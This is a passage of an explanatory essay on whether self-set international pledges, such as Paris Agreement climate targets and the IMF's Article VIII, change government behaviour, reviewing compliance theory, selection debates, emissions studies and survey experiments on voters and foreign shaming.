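# Can Self-Set International Pledges Change What Governments Do?

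## What self-set pledges are, and why keeping them proves little

A self-set pledge is a public international promise whose content the promising government chooses for itself, usually with no penalty for breaking it. In an ordinary treaty, by contrast, governments bargain over what everyone will do and then bind themselves to the result. *The Click-and-Commit World Order* (Durkee 2025) defines a pledge as an individually determined, non-reciprocal commitment. Each party makes its promise independently, not in exchange for another's, and loses only reputation if it falls short. The best-known examples concern climate change, and governments have recently made similar promises about AI safety.

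### Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement

Governments usually make such promises under an arrangement called pledge and review, in which they write their own pledges, report on their progress and let others examine the reports. The largest such arrangement is the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 climate treaty. Article 4 requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" a series of climate pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. Those duties are legally binding, but each government chooses its own target. Because the duty covers only contributions that a party "intends to achieve", a country that tries to meet its target and fails does not break any rule. Parties submit a new NDC every five years, and under Article 3 their efforts "will represent a progression over time".

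For the review half, the parties take stock of their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023. Each government also files a transparency report every two years, technical experts review it, and other governments then discuss that country's progress with it. The COP 31 Presidency's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which circulated at the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, counted 167 parties with new NDCs, 140 first transparency reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 parties in the discussion stage. The talks closed without agreement on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), but governments and reviewers had already done the work counted in the draft.

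Nothing in this machinery punishes a government for missing its target, or for choosing a feeble one. Why would anyone expect it to work?

### The case that states comply without punishment

In the 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, whom critics called the managerial school, argued that punishment matters much less to international agreements than people suppose. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), one of the school's main statements, proposed that states have a general propensity to comply with binding treaties on security, economics and the environment.

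Part of their reasoning is about efficiency. Weighing costs and benefits takes time and staff, so an official who faces a settled rule normally follows it, and a colleague who proposes an outright breach has a lot of persuading to do. Treaties also tend to suit the states that sign them. No state has to sign a treaty it dislikes, and by the time it signs, its own officials have usually debated the text at length. Before the ozone convention of 1985, for example, the US State Department cleared its negotiating position with nine other bodies, including NASA and the budget office. Governments also feel obliged to keep treaties, much as people feel obliged to obey the law.

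When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually attribute it to vague wording, lack of capacity or the time that large social changes take, and seldom to deliberate cheating. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much of these chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help, so sanctions would not have helped them. The managerial approach therefore responds to breaches with help, openness and talk, along with some tolerance for lapses that do not threaten the whole arrangement.

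Chayes and Chayes called the propensity to comply an assumption and doubted that anyone could test it in general. For example, it is unclear how a statistician should count Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Other members of the school were less cautious and presented the good compliance record as a finding.

### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

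In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but denied that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They illustrated this with a story about school orchestras.

A school board member who supported cuts to music funding wants to know whether they did harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a neighboring district that made no cuts, and she counts few mistakes in either. Since her district's orchestras now rehearse 75% less, she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras short of practice avoid embarrassment by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and she can't detect that change by counting mistakes.

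Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break, so the agreements that exist are disproportionately ones that governments find easy to keep. This tendency of governments to join, or promise, what they already meant to do is called selection. The problem is worse for self-set pledges, because under pledge and review each government chooses its own commitment, whereas treaty negotiators choose the terms together and some may end up with harder commitments than they wanted.

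The musical difficulty of a treaty is what Downs and colleagues call its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth matters because of the way temptation grows, which they show with a model of two trading states. Each begins with a tariff of 100% on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more if the other cuts and it does not. A treaty prescribes equal cuts, and if one side cheats, the other suspends cooperation for some number of periods. In the standard notation for repeated games, a treaty that prescribes a cut of size *x* holds if

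G(*x*) ≤ B(*x*) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, B is what a state loses in each period of suspended cooperation, *n* is the number of those periods, and δ is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of benefit that arrives a period later. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for a punishment of two periods and 19 for one that never ends. It cannot go higher.

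As tariff cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to get longer. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment. At a cut of 37.19%, even permanent retaliation is only just enough, and no punishment of this kind can sustain a deeper cut. The exact figures depend on the functions in the model and don't apply to emissions. The general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement wherever states are tempted to leave the effort to others. If governments were making only shallow agreements, we would therefore see high compliance with little enforcement.

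The model does not apply where states only want to match one another, as when they settle on a common technical standard, because nobody gains by deviating. Enforcement can also come from within a country, since Downs and colleagues count domestic law among the ways of enforcing a treaty.

Their historical evidence is suggestive, but it comes from selected cases. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at about the number the two sides already had or were building, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade commitments did deepen over decades, but enforcement grew too. The World Trade Organization made retaliation automatic unless its members unanimously object, whereas its predecessor had used sanctions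 once.

The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well. One cut strategic warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system that would have built those weapons no longer existed, so the treaties may have changed less than they seem to have. That is a fair reply, but it shows how much the argument depends on guesses about what would have happened without the treaties. They also concede that new technology, shifting prices, political transitions and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they complain that policymakers do not know how to produce such changes on purpose. If pledges can help produce them, the sceptics' conclusion is weaker.

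### Compliance, depth and effect

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) shows that a rule can have high compliance and little influence, or the reverse. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so whalers officially complied while changing almost nothing. The former Soviet states met many environmental targets in the 1990s because their economies had collapsed. Most drivers, by contrast, exceed speed limits, yet traffic probably moves more slowly than it would without them. Raustiala argues that to find out what a rule has done, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

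In a hypothetical case, a government expects its existing policies to cut emissions by 20% over ten years, and it pledges a 20% cut. It then loses an election. Without the pledge, its successor would have dropped some of the policies and cut emissions by only 12%. Because of the pledge, the successor keeps them, and emissions fall by 20%.

| Quantity | Definition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The actual cut is at least equal to the pledged cut | 20 against 20: full |
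| Depth at signing | Pledged cut minus the cut that the government expected to make anyway | 20 − 20 = 0 points |
| Effect | Actual cut minus the cut that would have happened without the pledge | 20 − 12 = 8 points |

A sceptic who looked at this pledge on the day of signature would call it empty. Ten years later the same sceptic would observe that the country had done just what it planned to do all along. Both observations are correct, and the pledge still accounts for 8 points of the cut. For any government that hits its target exactly,

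effect = depth at signing + (expected cut − counterfactual cut)

and the term in brackets is the amount by which the original plans would have decayed. Selection explains why depth at signing is so often near zero. To get from a shallow pledge to a useless one, the sceptic must add that plans carry themselves out. Plans often don't. Governments fall, recessions arrive and ministers lose interest.

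Downs and colleagues define depth as how far a state departs from what it would have done without the agreement. The pledge in the example therefore has a depth of 8 points, so the example does not refute them on their own definition. The pledge looks shallow only when compared with the status quo at signing or the previous trend, which they suggest as stand-ins for what the state would otherwise have done, since that cannot be observed.

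The example also doesn't answer their harder question. The successor wanted to cut 12%, so the pledge requires 8 points more than it would choose. That gives it the kind of temptation to break the pledge that the tariff model describes, and no foreign government is threatening it. The example assumes that something holds it to 20% without explaining what. There may also be a second selection effect, if governments make pledges mainly where their plans are already safe because every major party supports them or clean technology has become cheap. The plans of the countries that pledge would then have survived without a pledge. An outsider sees a pledge of 20% and a cut of 20% whether the pledge protected the plan or the plan was never at risk.

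Two current comparisons of projected warming can mislead in the same way, because neither estimates what warming would have been without the pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if every government fully delivers its targets for 2030 and 2035. Its method includes a rule for targets weaker than the path a country is already on. On these numbers, the latest pledges add very little to existing policy, but existing policy includes whatever earlier pledges brought about, so the small gap doesn't show that pledging had no effect. The draft from the COP 31 Presidency makes the opposite mistake. It cites as a sign of the treaty's success that expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C, on some projections made before Paris, to around 2.6°C with full delivery of national plans. Cheaper renewable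 energy, which the draft also mentions, may account for a good part of that fall.

A pledge that only protects existing plans guards against backsliding, but some problems require governments to go well beyond their plans, and for those the pledge must also be ambitious when it is signed. Self-set pledges may have an advantage here, because governments that worry about breaking the law write cautious treaties, while a promise without legal force leaves them freer to aim high. Raustiala gives an example from the European agreements on air pollution. A binding protocol required only a freeze on nitrogen oxide emissions, and a group of states went further with a non-binding promise to cut them by 30%. Detailed case studies suggest that the promise led to regulation that would probably not have happened otherwise, though Raustiala admits that this claim depends heavily on counterfactual reasoning.

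### What could hold a government to its word

If foreign punishment is absent, other forces must do the work. There are eight serious candidates:

- Voters may punish a government for breaking its word on a policy that they would otherwise have ignored.
- Activists may campaign on the promise as a standard that the government has already accepted.
- Parliaments may write the promise into national law, and courts may then order the government to keep it.
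- Officials may treat a leader's promise as an instruction and build plans, budgets and careers around it.
- Investors and other governments may come to expect the promised future and prepare for it, which makes it cheaper to reach.
- Governments may discover, through reporting and review, which policies work.
- Officials may repeat a standard until they follow it as a matter of course.
- Negotiators may use a weak first commitment as the base for a stronger one.

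Each of these mechanisms is plausible but hard to demonstrate. A convincing case must trace how the pledge changed behavior and identify people who acted differently because of it. It must also show that selection does not explain the result, either by comparing the government statistically with similar ones that made no pledge or by closely studying what it would otherwise have done. Finally, it must state when the mechanism would fail, since a mechanism compatible with every outcome does not explain any of them. For instance, pressure from activists presumably works only if the government has some reason to listen. If pledges appeared to work just as well in countries where nobody could protest, something other than activism would have to be responsible.

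## Whether countries with pledges did more than they otherwise would have

If any of these mechanisms works, countries that made pledges should have done more than similar countries that made none. Similar countries are hard to find. In 2005 political scientists argued over how to find them, using a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as their test case.

### Article VIII of the IMF treaty

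A government that accepts the IMF's Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. For example, an importer must be able to get foreign currency to pay a supplier abroad. Each IMF member decides whether and when to accept the obligation, but cannot withdraw later. The IMF doesn't reward members directly for accepting or punish them for declining. Governments take on the obligation voluntarily, much as they make self-set pledges, but the rule is the same for every member.

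In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that, after controlling for economic conditions, governments that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than those that had not. She argued that the promise constrained them because a government that broke it would lose credibility with markets.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses the same data, on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, but reaches a different conclusion. Signing may have screened for governments that already meant to comply. Signatories had restrictions on payments in 26% of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76%, but much of that gap opened before countries signed. Starting about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Even before that drop, they restricted payments less than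 countries that never signed. IMF officials contributed to this pattern because they usually pressed members to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign.

A statistician can control for growth or currency reserves, but a finance minister's new faith in free markets appears in no dataset, and it could lead a government both to sign and to lift restrictions. Von Stein's model allows for this by giving each decision an unobserved part:

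a government signs if (observed factors) + μ > 0

a government restricts payments if (observed factors) + ε > 0

If governments that are unusually keen to sign are also unusually reluctant to restrict payments, for reasons the data don't capture, an ordinary regression counts that reluctance as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated separate restriction equations for signatories and non-signatories. Among signatories, the correlation between unmeasured influences on signing and unmeasured influences on restrictions was −0.53, which fits this pattern. She then used each equation to predict how the average non-signatory would behave. In these predictions, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

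Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise would harm a government, mainly governments that expect to keep it will make it. A government that plans to sign may also change its policies early to make sure it can comply, in which case some of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this possibility and doubted it because restrictions gradually returned a couple of years after signature, which would be surprising if governments had just spent years building a reputation.

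Simmons and Hopkins also criticized von Stein's model. It needs a factor that affects whether a country signs but is otherwise unrelated to its restrictions, and von Stein gave no reason to think that hers qualified. She also included a variable marking the years after signature. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicts signing perfectly, which makes estimates from this kind of model unreliable.

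They then reran her model with the correlations set to zero, which assumes there is no hidden selection. For a country one year past its last restriction, the estimated effect was 16 points, compared with 13 when they allowed for selection. Hidden selection therefore explained little of the drop from Simmons's estimate of 27 points. Most of the drop came from other modeling choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. This is a mixed result for Simmons, because an equally reasonable technique would have cut her original estimate roughly in half.

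For their own estimate, they matched countries that signed with countries that did not but had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and had similar income, growth and IMF borrowing. They also matched on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement, as rough measures of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points.

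Matching assumes that no unobserved factor drives both decisions, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. If a government converts to free markets in the year it signs, it will look just like its partner in the four years before, and the analysis will count the conversion as an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also found partners for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories. In one of the matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. These countries had done far less in advance than von Stein's typical signatory, so the two sides were to some extent describing different countries.

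A later matching study by T. Camber Warren and co-authors found that the effect of signing was conditional, and that a government's shift to the left or right changed how likely it was to comply. Such shifts matter for the claim that pledges protect plans, because the new government did not make the promise. Signing Article VIII probably restrained some governments for a year or two, but no one has ruled out that they acted differently because their own preferences had changed.

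### Climate pledges and emissions

The same problem affects estimates for climate pledges. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (De Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) examines carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 186 countries up to 2018. It covers the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave mainly industrialized countries fixed targets; the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, under which governments proposed their own; and the Paris Agreement.

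Their regressions control for income, population, urbanization, permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. To deal with selection, they first estimated how likely each country was to sign, given its income, population, urbanization and recent emissions. They then gave more weight to signatories that resembled non-signatories, and to non-signatories that resembled signatories. The comparison therefore relies more on countries that could plausibly have either signed or not signed.

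| Agreement | Average change in signatories' emissions | Average change in non-signatories' emissions | Estimated effect of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto (2005–2012) | −8% | +18% | 34% lower emissions |
| Copenhagen (2010–2018) | +10% | +24% | 14% lower emissions |

The averages give large emitters more weight, and the Kyoto averages cover all greenhouse gases. Having a target that the researchers could quantify was associated with emissions about a further 10% lower.

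It is hard to believe that the Kyoto estimate reflects only the treaty's effect. Together, the Kyoto targets that de Silva and Tenreyro could quantify allowed emissions to rise 7% above their 2005 level, largely because Russia's target was set against its very high emissions in 1990. Yet the estimate puts emissions a third below what they would otherwise have been. They argue that Kyoto mainly prevented increases, since emissions rose steeply in the countries that did not sign. This explanation works only if signatories would otherwise have followed a similar path. But most signatories were rich or formerly communist countries, and the weights include no measure of political will or of how fast heavy industry was growing. The reductions also appear a year before Kyoto took legal force in 2005. Governments had agreed to it in 1997 and could have started early, but the same pattern would appear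 if they were going to cut emissions anyway.

The Copenhagen Accord is closer to a test of self-set pledges, and its estimated effect is smaller. That effect was no longer statistically significant when de Silva and Tenreyro estimated it year by year.

The record of which countries met their targets also supports the sceptics. Relatively few countries exceeded their targets, and those that did tended to have easier ones. Every country whose Kyoto target allowed emissions to rise from 2005 levels met it, except Croatia.

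De Silva and Tenreyro found no effect from the Paris Agreement, but their data stop two years after it entered into force. More years of data would only partly help, because 176 countries in their sample signed, leaving hardly any to compare them with. Researchers can instead compare emissions before and after the agreement. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025) does this for 106 middle-income countries from 1980 to 2023, modeling Paris as a break in their emissions. But cheaper renewable energy could equally explain a change in trend after 2015.

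Another approach is to ask informed people to imagine a world without the Paris Agreement. For *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, the OECD asked 178 outside experts, most of them academics, and officials from 64 countries to rate their agreement with various statements from 0 to 100. Officials averaged 70 when asked whether their country's climate policies were stringent in 2024, and 41 when asked to imagine 2024 without Paris. The outside experts, asked whether cutting emissions was an international priority, averaged 63 for 2015, 65 for 2024 and 45 for a 2024 without Paris, which suggests that they think the treaty mostly prevented backsliding. These are opinions about a hypothetical world, and officials who work on climate policy have reasons to think that the treaty mattered.

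Laboratory experiments largely avoid selection, because the experimenter sets the rules. The OECD describes a 2025 experiment by Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim in which most participants joined voluntary agreements and kept their pledges, but pledged so little that emissions barely fell. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, adding a review process raised pledges much more than contributions. Sceptics would have predicted both results. However, the players had no voters, courts or civil servants to answer to, so the experiments leave out most of the pressures that might make a real government keep its pledge.

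### Bold pledges and credible pledges

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, surveyed experts and found that the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones. Europe's credibility was exceptionally high. According to the OECD, the sample was 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries. They rated how ambitious pledges were for a country's economic capacity, and how likely governments were to deliver them. The result is the opposite of what one might expect from the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, which implies that deeper commitments are harder to sustain.

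The survey counts against the cruder suspicion that bold pledges are mostly bluster, but it does not refute the sceptics. Suppose one country expects to cut its emissions by 40% and pledges 40%, while an equally rich country expects to cut 10% and pledges 15%. The first pledge is bolder and more likely to be kept, but only the second requires anything beyond existing plans. Across countries, bolder pledges can be more credible simply because willing governments promise more, even if each government would find a bolder pledge harder to keep. To test for this trade-off, researchers would have to follow the same government as it raised its pledge.

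Victor and colleagues also found that the quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions were statistically unimportant. This is evidence against the view that governments keep pledges only when cuts are cheap. But it does not rule out that governments pledged cuts they already had the political will to make, and good institutions could help a government carry out its plans with or without a pledge. According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, experts in most countries outside the wealthy world cited air pollution and economic growth as major drivers of their countries' pledges. Governments with those motives may have wanted many of the cuts anyway.

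The experts' ratings are also forecasts, and they are somewhat old. According to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, the researchers finished the survey in 2020. The OECD notes that the experts' ratings did not correlate strongly with Climate Action Tracker's.

### Treaties in general

The evidence on treaties across all fields is more discouraging. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarizes their team's 2022 synthesis of 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies reported enough detail to combine statistically, and that these covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian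 crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

Outside trade and finance, the team found that enforcement was the only design feature that could make treaties work better. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This gives reason to doubt that pledge and review works, since it relies on transparency.

This finding deserves somewhat less weight because negotiators may add oversight where they expect the most trouble, which would make oversight look useless in a comparison across treaties. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some treaties may lack rigorous studies.

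Their result on timing is more encouraging for self-set pledges. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest effects. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects when measured from ratification and none when measured from entry into legal force. The team infers that treaties work by socializing governments during negotiation and signing. If so, a promise could change behavior without becoming law. But von Stein's data give reason for caution, because governments that sign because they have already decided to change will also improve around the time of signature.

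### What an average can reveal about a mechanism

If the total effect is near zero and none of the mechanisms does harm, none can have a large average effect across the countries studied. A mechanism could still have a large effect in some of them. For example, if activists can hold governments to their pledges in a quarter of countries, and this cuts emissions there by 12%, the average cut across all the countries is 3%. Estimates as imprecise as the matched one for Article VIII would probably not detect an effect of that size.

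A large total effect is also hard to interpret, because it could come from voters, officials or new laws. De Silva and Tenreyro estimated the effects of pledges and carbon taxes in separate regressions, so their results don't show how much of a pledge's effect came through a tax. Including both in one regression would not solve this, because controlling for a tax that a government introduced because of its pledge hides part of the pledge's effect. But if the government would have introduced the tax anyway, omitting it overstates the pledge's effect.

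Comparisons between countries also miss effects that cross borders. If pledges persuade manufacturers to build more solar factories, panels become cheaper everywhere and emissions fall in countries with and without pledges. The gap between the two groups then understates what the pledges achieved. The effects of shared expectations and spreading norms would also cross borders, so testing them requires evidence from inside companies and governments. Voters are easier to study, because a researcher can tell some people about a pledge and not others, then compare what the two groups demand.

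## How a pledge changes what voters demand

A pledge could change policy through voters in four steps. A government announces a target. Citizens hear about it and judge the government against it. If the government falls short, it loses some of their support. Leaders who see this coming do more than they otherwise would. Experiments have tested fairly well how people judge a government against its target, but it is harder to find out whether ordinary voters hear about pledges at all and whether leaders adjust.

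### The target as a yardstick

Most people have little idea whether a 10% cut in emissions is a lot, but if their government has promised 25%, they can at least see that 10% falls short. Behavioral economists use the term "reference point" for a level that people compare outcomes with, and falling short of it feels like a loss. Tingley and Tomz apply this idea to climate pledges in *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2020). They suggest that citizens judge a policy partly by how far it is from the one they would choose themselves, and partly by how far it is from the government's target.

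In late 2018, after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, researchers asked 2,230 American adults to imagine the future. In one version, the country joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years. In the other, it refused to join and made no pledge. Participants then compared three policies, two at a time: a 25% cut that would add $32 a month to household energy costs, a 10% cut that would add $10, and no new laws.

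A pledge raised support for the 25% cut over doing nothing from 64% to 78%. The effect was larger when the alternative was the 10% cut, with support for the 25% cut rising from 36% to 65%. The pledge made no difference when the choice was between the 10% cut and doing nothing, both of which would have broken the promise. About three-quarters chose the 10% cut with or without a pledge.

When the choice was between a 25% cut and no cut, the pledge raised support for the cut from 76% to 86% among Democrats and from 46% to 66% among Republicans. Half the participants also read that the agreement has no legal or economic penalties for breaking a promise, but this did not affect the results. Participants may have thought it wrong to break a promise, or expected it to hurt the country in other ways, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these motives.

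A second experiment, with 1,574 people, varied the price of the 25% cut. The table combines its results with those of the first experiment and shows support without a pledge, followed by support with one.

| Monthly cost of the 25% cut | Prefer it to doing nothing | Prefer it to a 10% cut costing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 68% → 82% | 53% → 77% |
| $32 | 64% → 78% | 36% → 65% |
| $64 | 59% → 74% | 27% → 63% |
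| $128 | 52% → 66% | 19% → 45% |

The pledge added about the same amount of support at every price when the alternative was doing nothing. When the alternative was the 10% cut, it created a new majority only at the two middle prices. Most people would pay $16 without a pledge, and most refused to pay $128 even with one.

### Promising too much or too little

If the target works as a reference point, its level should matter. In a third experiment, with 1,248 people, Tingley and Tomz changed the pledge to either 10% or 30% and kept the original policies and prices.

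| Choice | No pledge | Pledge of 10% | Pledge of 25% | Pledge of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over nothing | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| 10% cut over nothing | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

Support for the 25% cut was highest when the government had pledged exactly that. Pledging 30% backfired mainly in comparison with pledging 25%, since support for the 25% cut was still higher than with no pledge. Tingley and Tomz say the 30% pledge backfired because both options then broke the promise, which blurred the difference between them.

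The low pledge is more worrying. When the government had promised only 10%, support for going further fell from 36% to 28%, because the modest policy now counted as keeping the country's word. The same pledge made people more willing to defend the modest policy against doing nothing. If governments promise roughly what they already plan, as sceptics expect, voters would help protect the plan from a later government that wanted to drop it, but they would also become less interested in anything more ambitious. Tingley and Tomz see this as an argument for the Paris Agreement's five-year renewals, which let a government promise what it can deliver now and raise the target later.

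The wording of the experiments probably exaggerates these effects. Participants who read about a pledge also saw a sentence under each policy saying whether it would honor or violate the pledge, and voters rarely see such labels. The analysis also includes only people who passed checks that they had understood the scenario. The comparison group read about a government that openly refused to join, so some participants may have been following the government's lead on climate policy and cared little about the promise. That would not easily explain the third experiment, though. A government that pledges 30% presumably wants cuts more than one that pledges 25%, yet participants supported the 25% cut less when the government had pledged 30%, which suggests that the number itself matters.

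### From opinions to votes

A voter who dislikes a broken promise may still vote for the politician who broke it. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) tried to approximate a real election more closely by showing 2,013 Americans ten pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, who varied at random in party, age, race, tax policy and eight other respects. Some candidates promised to meet the US pledge under the Paris Agreement, and others said they would miss it to keep fossil fuel energy cheap.

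Candidates who embraced the pledge won 53% of their contests, compared with 47% for those who rejected it. This six-point gap was larger than the effect of any position on healthcare or immigration, although promising tax cuts only for the rich lowered a candidate's win rate by 16 points. Nearly all of the gap came from Democrats, among whom rejecting the pledge lowered a candidate's win rate by 13 points. Rejecting it raised the rate slightly among Republicans.

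Party loyalty limited how much support candidates lost by rejecting the pledge, even among Democrats. In contests between the parties, Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67% of the time, and 60% of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. Rejecting it is riskier in Democratic primaries, where voters can switch candidates without helping the other party. There, it lowered a candidate's support by 14 points.

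These results don't separate the effect of the promise from that of the policy, since a candidate who would miss the target also offered weaker climate action and cheaper energy. A later experiment by Casler and colleagues, with about 2,000 people, separates them better. Everyone read about a president who took office after the US had made a climate promise and then enacted policies that gave more support and tax benefits to electric cars and renewable energy. Half also read that independent monitors thought these policies made the country much more likely to keep that promise. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.58 in this group and 0.55 in the other. Some of this small difference may reflect approval of policies that work, with or without a promise.

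Republicans reacted quite differently across experiments. When Tingley and Tomz asked them to choose between policies, a pledge changed their choices a lot. In another of Casler and colleagues' experiments, which described only whether a president had met a pledge, Republicans disapproved of failure, though much less than Democrats did. When they chose between candidates, the pledge no longer won their votes. Many people seem to think that a country should keep its word, but give this little weight when they are also considering party and energy prices.

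All of this assumes that voters know about the pledge. Casler and colleagues examined about 95,000 short clips of television news about climate change from 2009 to 2020. Clips that mentioned the Paris Agreement were 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "meet", "fail" or "target". They take this as evidence that the agreement gives viewers a simple test of whether a country is on track. The measure is crude, since one clip counted because it mentioned Trump's campaign "promise" to leave the agreement. It also doesn't measure how many viewers remember their country's target.

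### Criticism from abroad

Someone may therefore have to tell voters that their government has fallen short. Domestic activists often do so, and other governments can too. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that their country had pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Each participant read that the government then met the pledge, made only a 5% cut, or did nothing. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

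| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Voters seem to do little to enforce pledges unprompted. Without foreign criticism, a government that delivered a fifth of what it had promised had approval only nine points lower than one that delivered everything. When foreign governments criticized only the one that fell short, the gap grew to about 30 points.

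Governments that do only part of what they pledged are the most vulnerable to foreign criticism, because the public is undecided about them. A government that does nothing already looks bad without foreign criticism, and one that has kept its promise has an obvious defense. The critics in the experiment also reminded people that the government had broken its promise, which the version without criticism did not say explicitly. Some of the 22-point drop may come from that reminder, in which case criticism from a domestic newspaper could have much the same effect as criticism from a foreign minister.

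Governments can blunt the criticism. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, a government that admitted its critics were right, apologized and promised to do more lost only eight points from criticism of a 5% cut. It lost 16 points when it instead told foreigners not to meddle. Defiance helped among Republicans and independents but hurt among Democrats. Apologizing is easy, and Tingley and Tomz leave open how long the public would accept apologies from a government that never followed through. In a further experiment, it made no clear difference whether the critics were American allies.

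Foreign criticism could also provoke a nationalist reaction against climate policy, a danger New Security Beat illustrates with Jair Bolsonaro's Brazil. The American experiments show little sign of this on average. Republican approval of a government that had fully met its pledge rose five points when foreigners criticized it, but criticism of a 5% cut lowered approval by 15 points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats.

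Evidence from other countries is mostly expert opinion. In 2023, Astrid Dannenberg, David Victor and co-authors published a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% supported using the Paris reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate performance. Respondents with the highest expectations tended to come from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about climate change and ambitious, credible pledges, as in Europe. Expectations were lowest in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

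If the researchers are right, shaming works mainly on governments that already want to act. That limits what it can achieve, but it could still be useful when circumstances change. The researchers point to the surge in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, when European governments had reasons to return to coal. They think visible pledges plausibly helped keep emissions in line with earlier goals. Other possible explanations include European climate laws and the high price of all fossil fuels, and a survey of expectations cannot show which is correct.

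### Leaders who choose pledges with an election ahead

So far the pledge has been a fact that voters respond to. But leaders choose it, and they can anticipate the response. Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, model that choice in a country with two parties. The Green party finds emissions cuts less costly than the Brown party does, and the median voter is in between. Whichever party is in office sets a pledge. An election follows, the winner decides how far to cut, and other countries shame the winner if it appears to have missed the pledge. A party's payoff from policy is

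u = A − (λ/2)a²

where A is the total cut by all countries, *a* is the country's own cut and λ measures how costly the party finds cuts. Left alone, each party would cut by 1/λ. Faced with a higher pledge *y*, and with monitors who measure its cut accurately, it keeps the pledge only if

(λ/2)(y − 1/λ)² ≤ σ

where σ is the cost of shaming. The left side is what the party loses by going beyond the cut it prefers. Since this loss grows with the square of the gap, each party has a highest pledge that it is willing to keep. Above that level it gives up, accepts the shame and goes back to its preferred cut.

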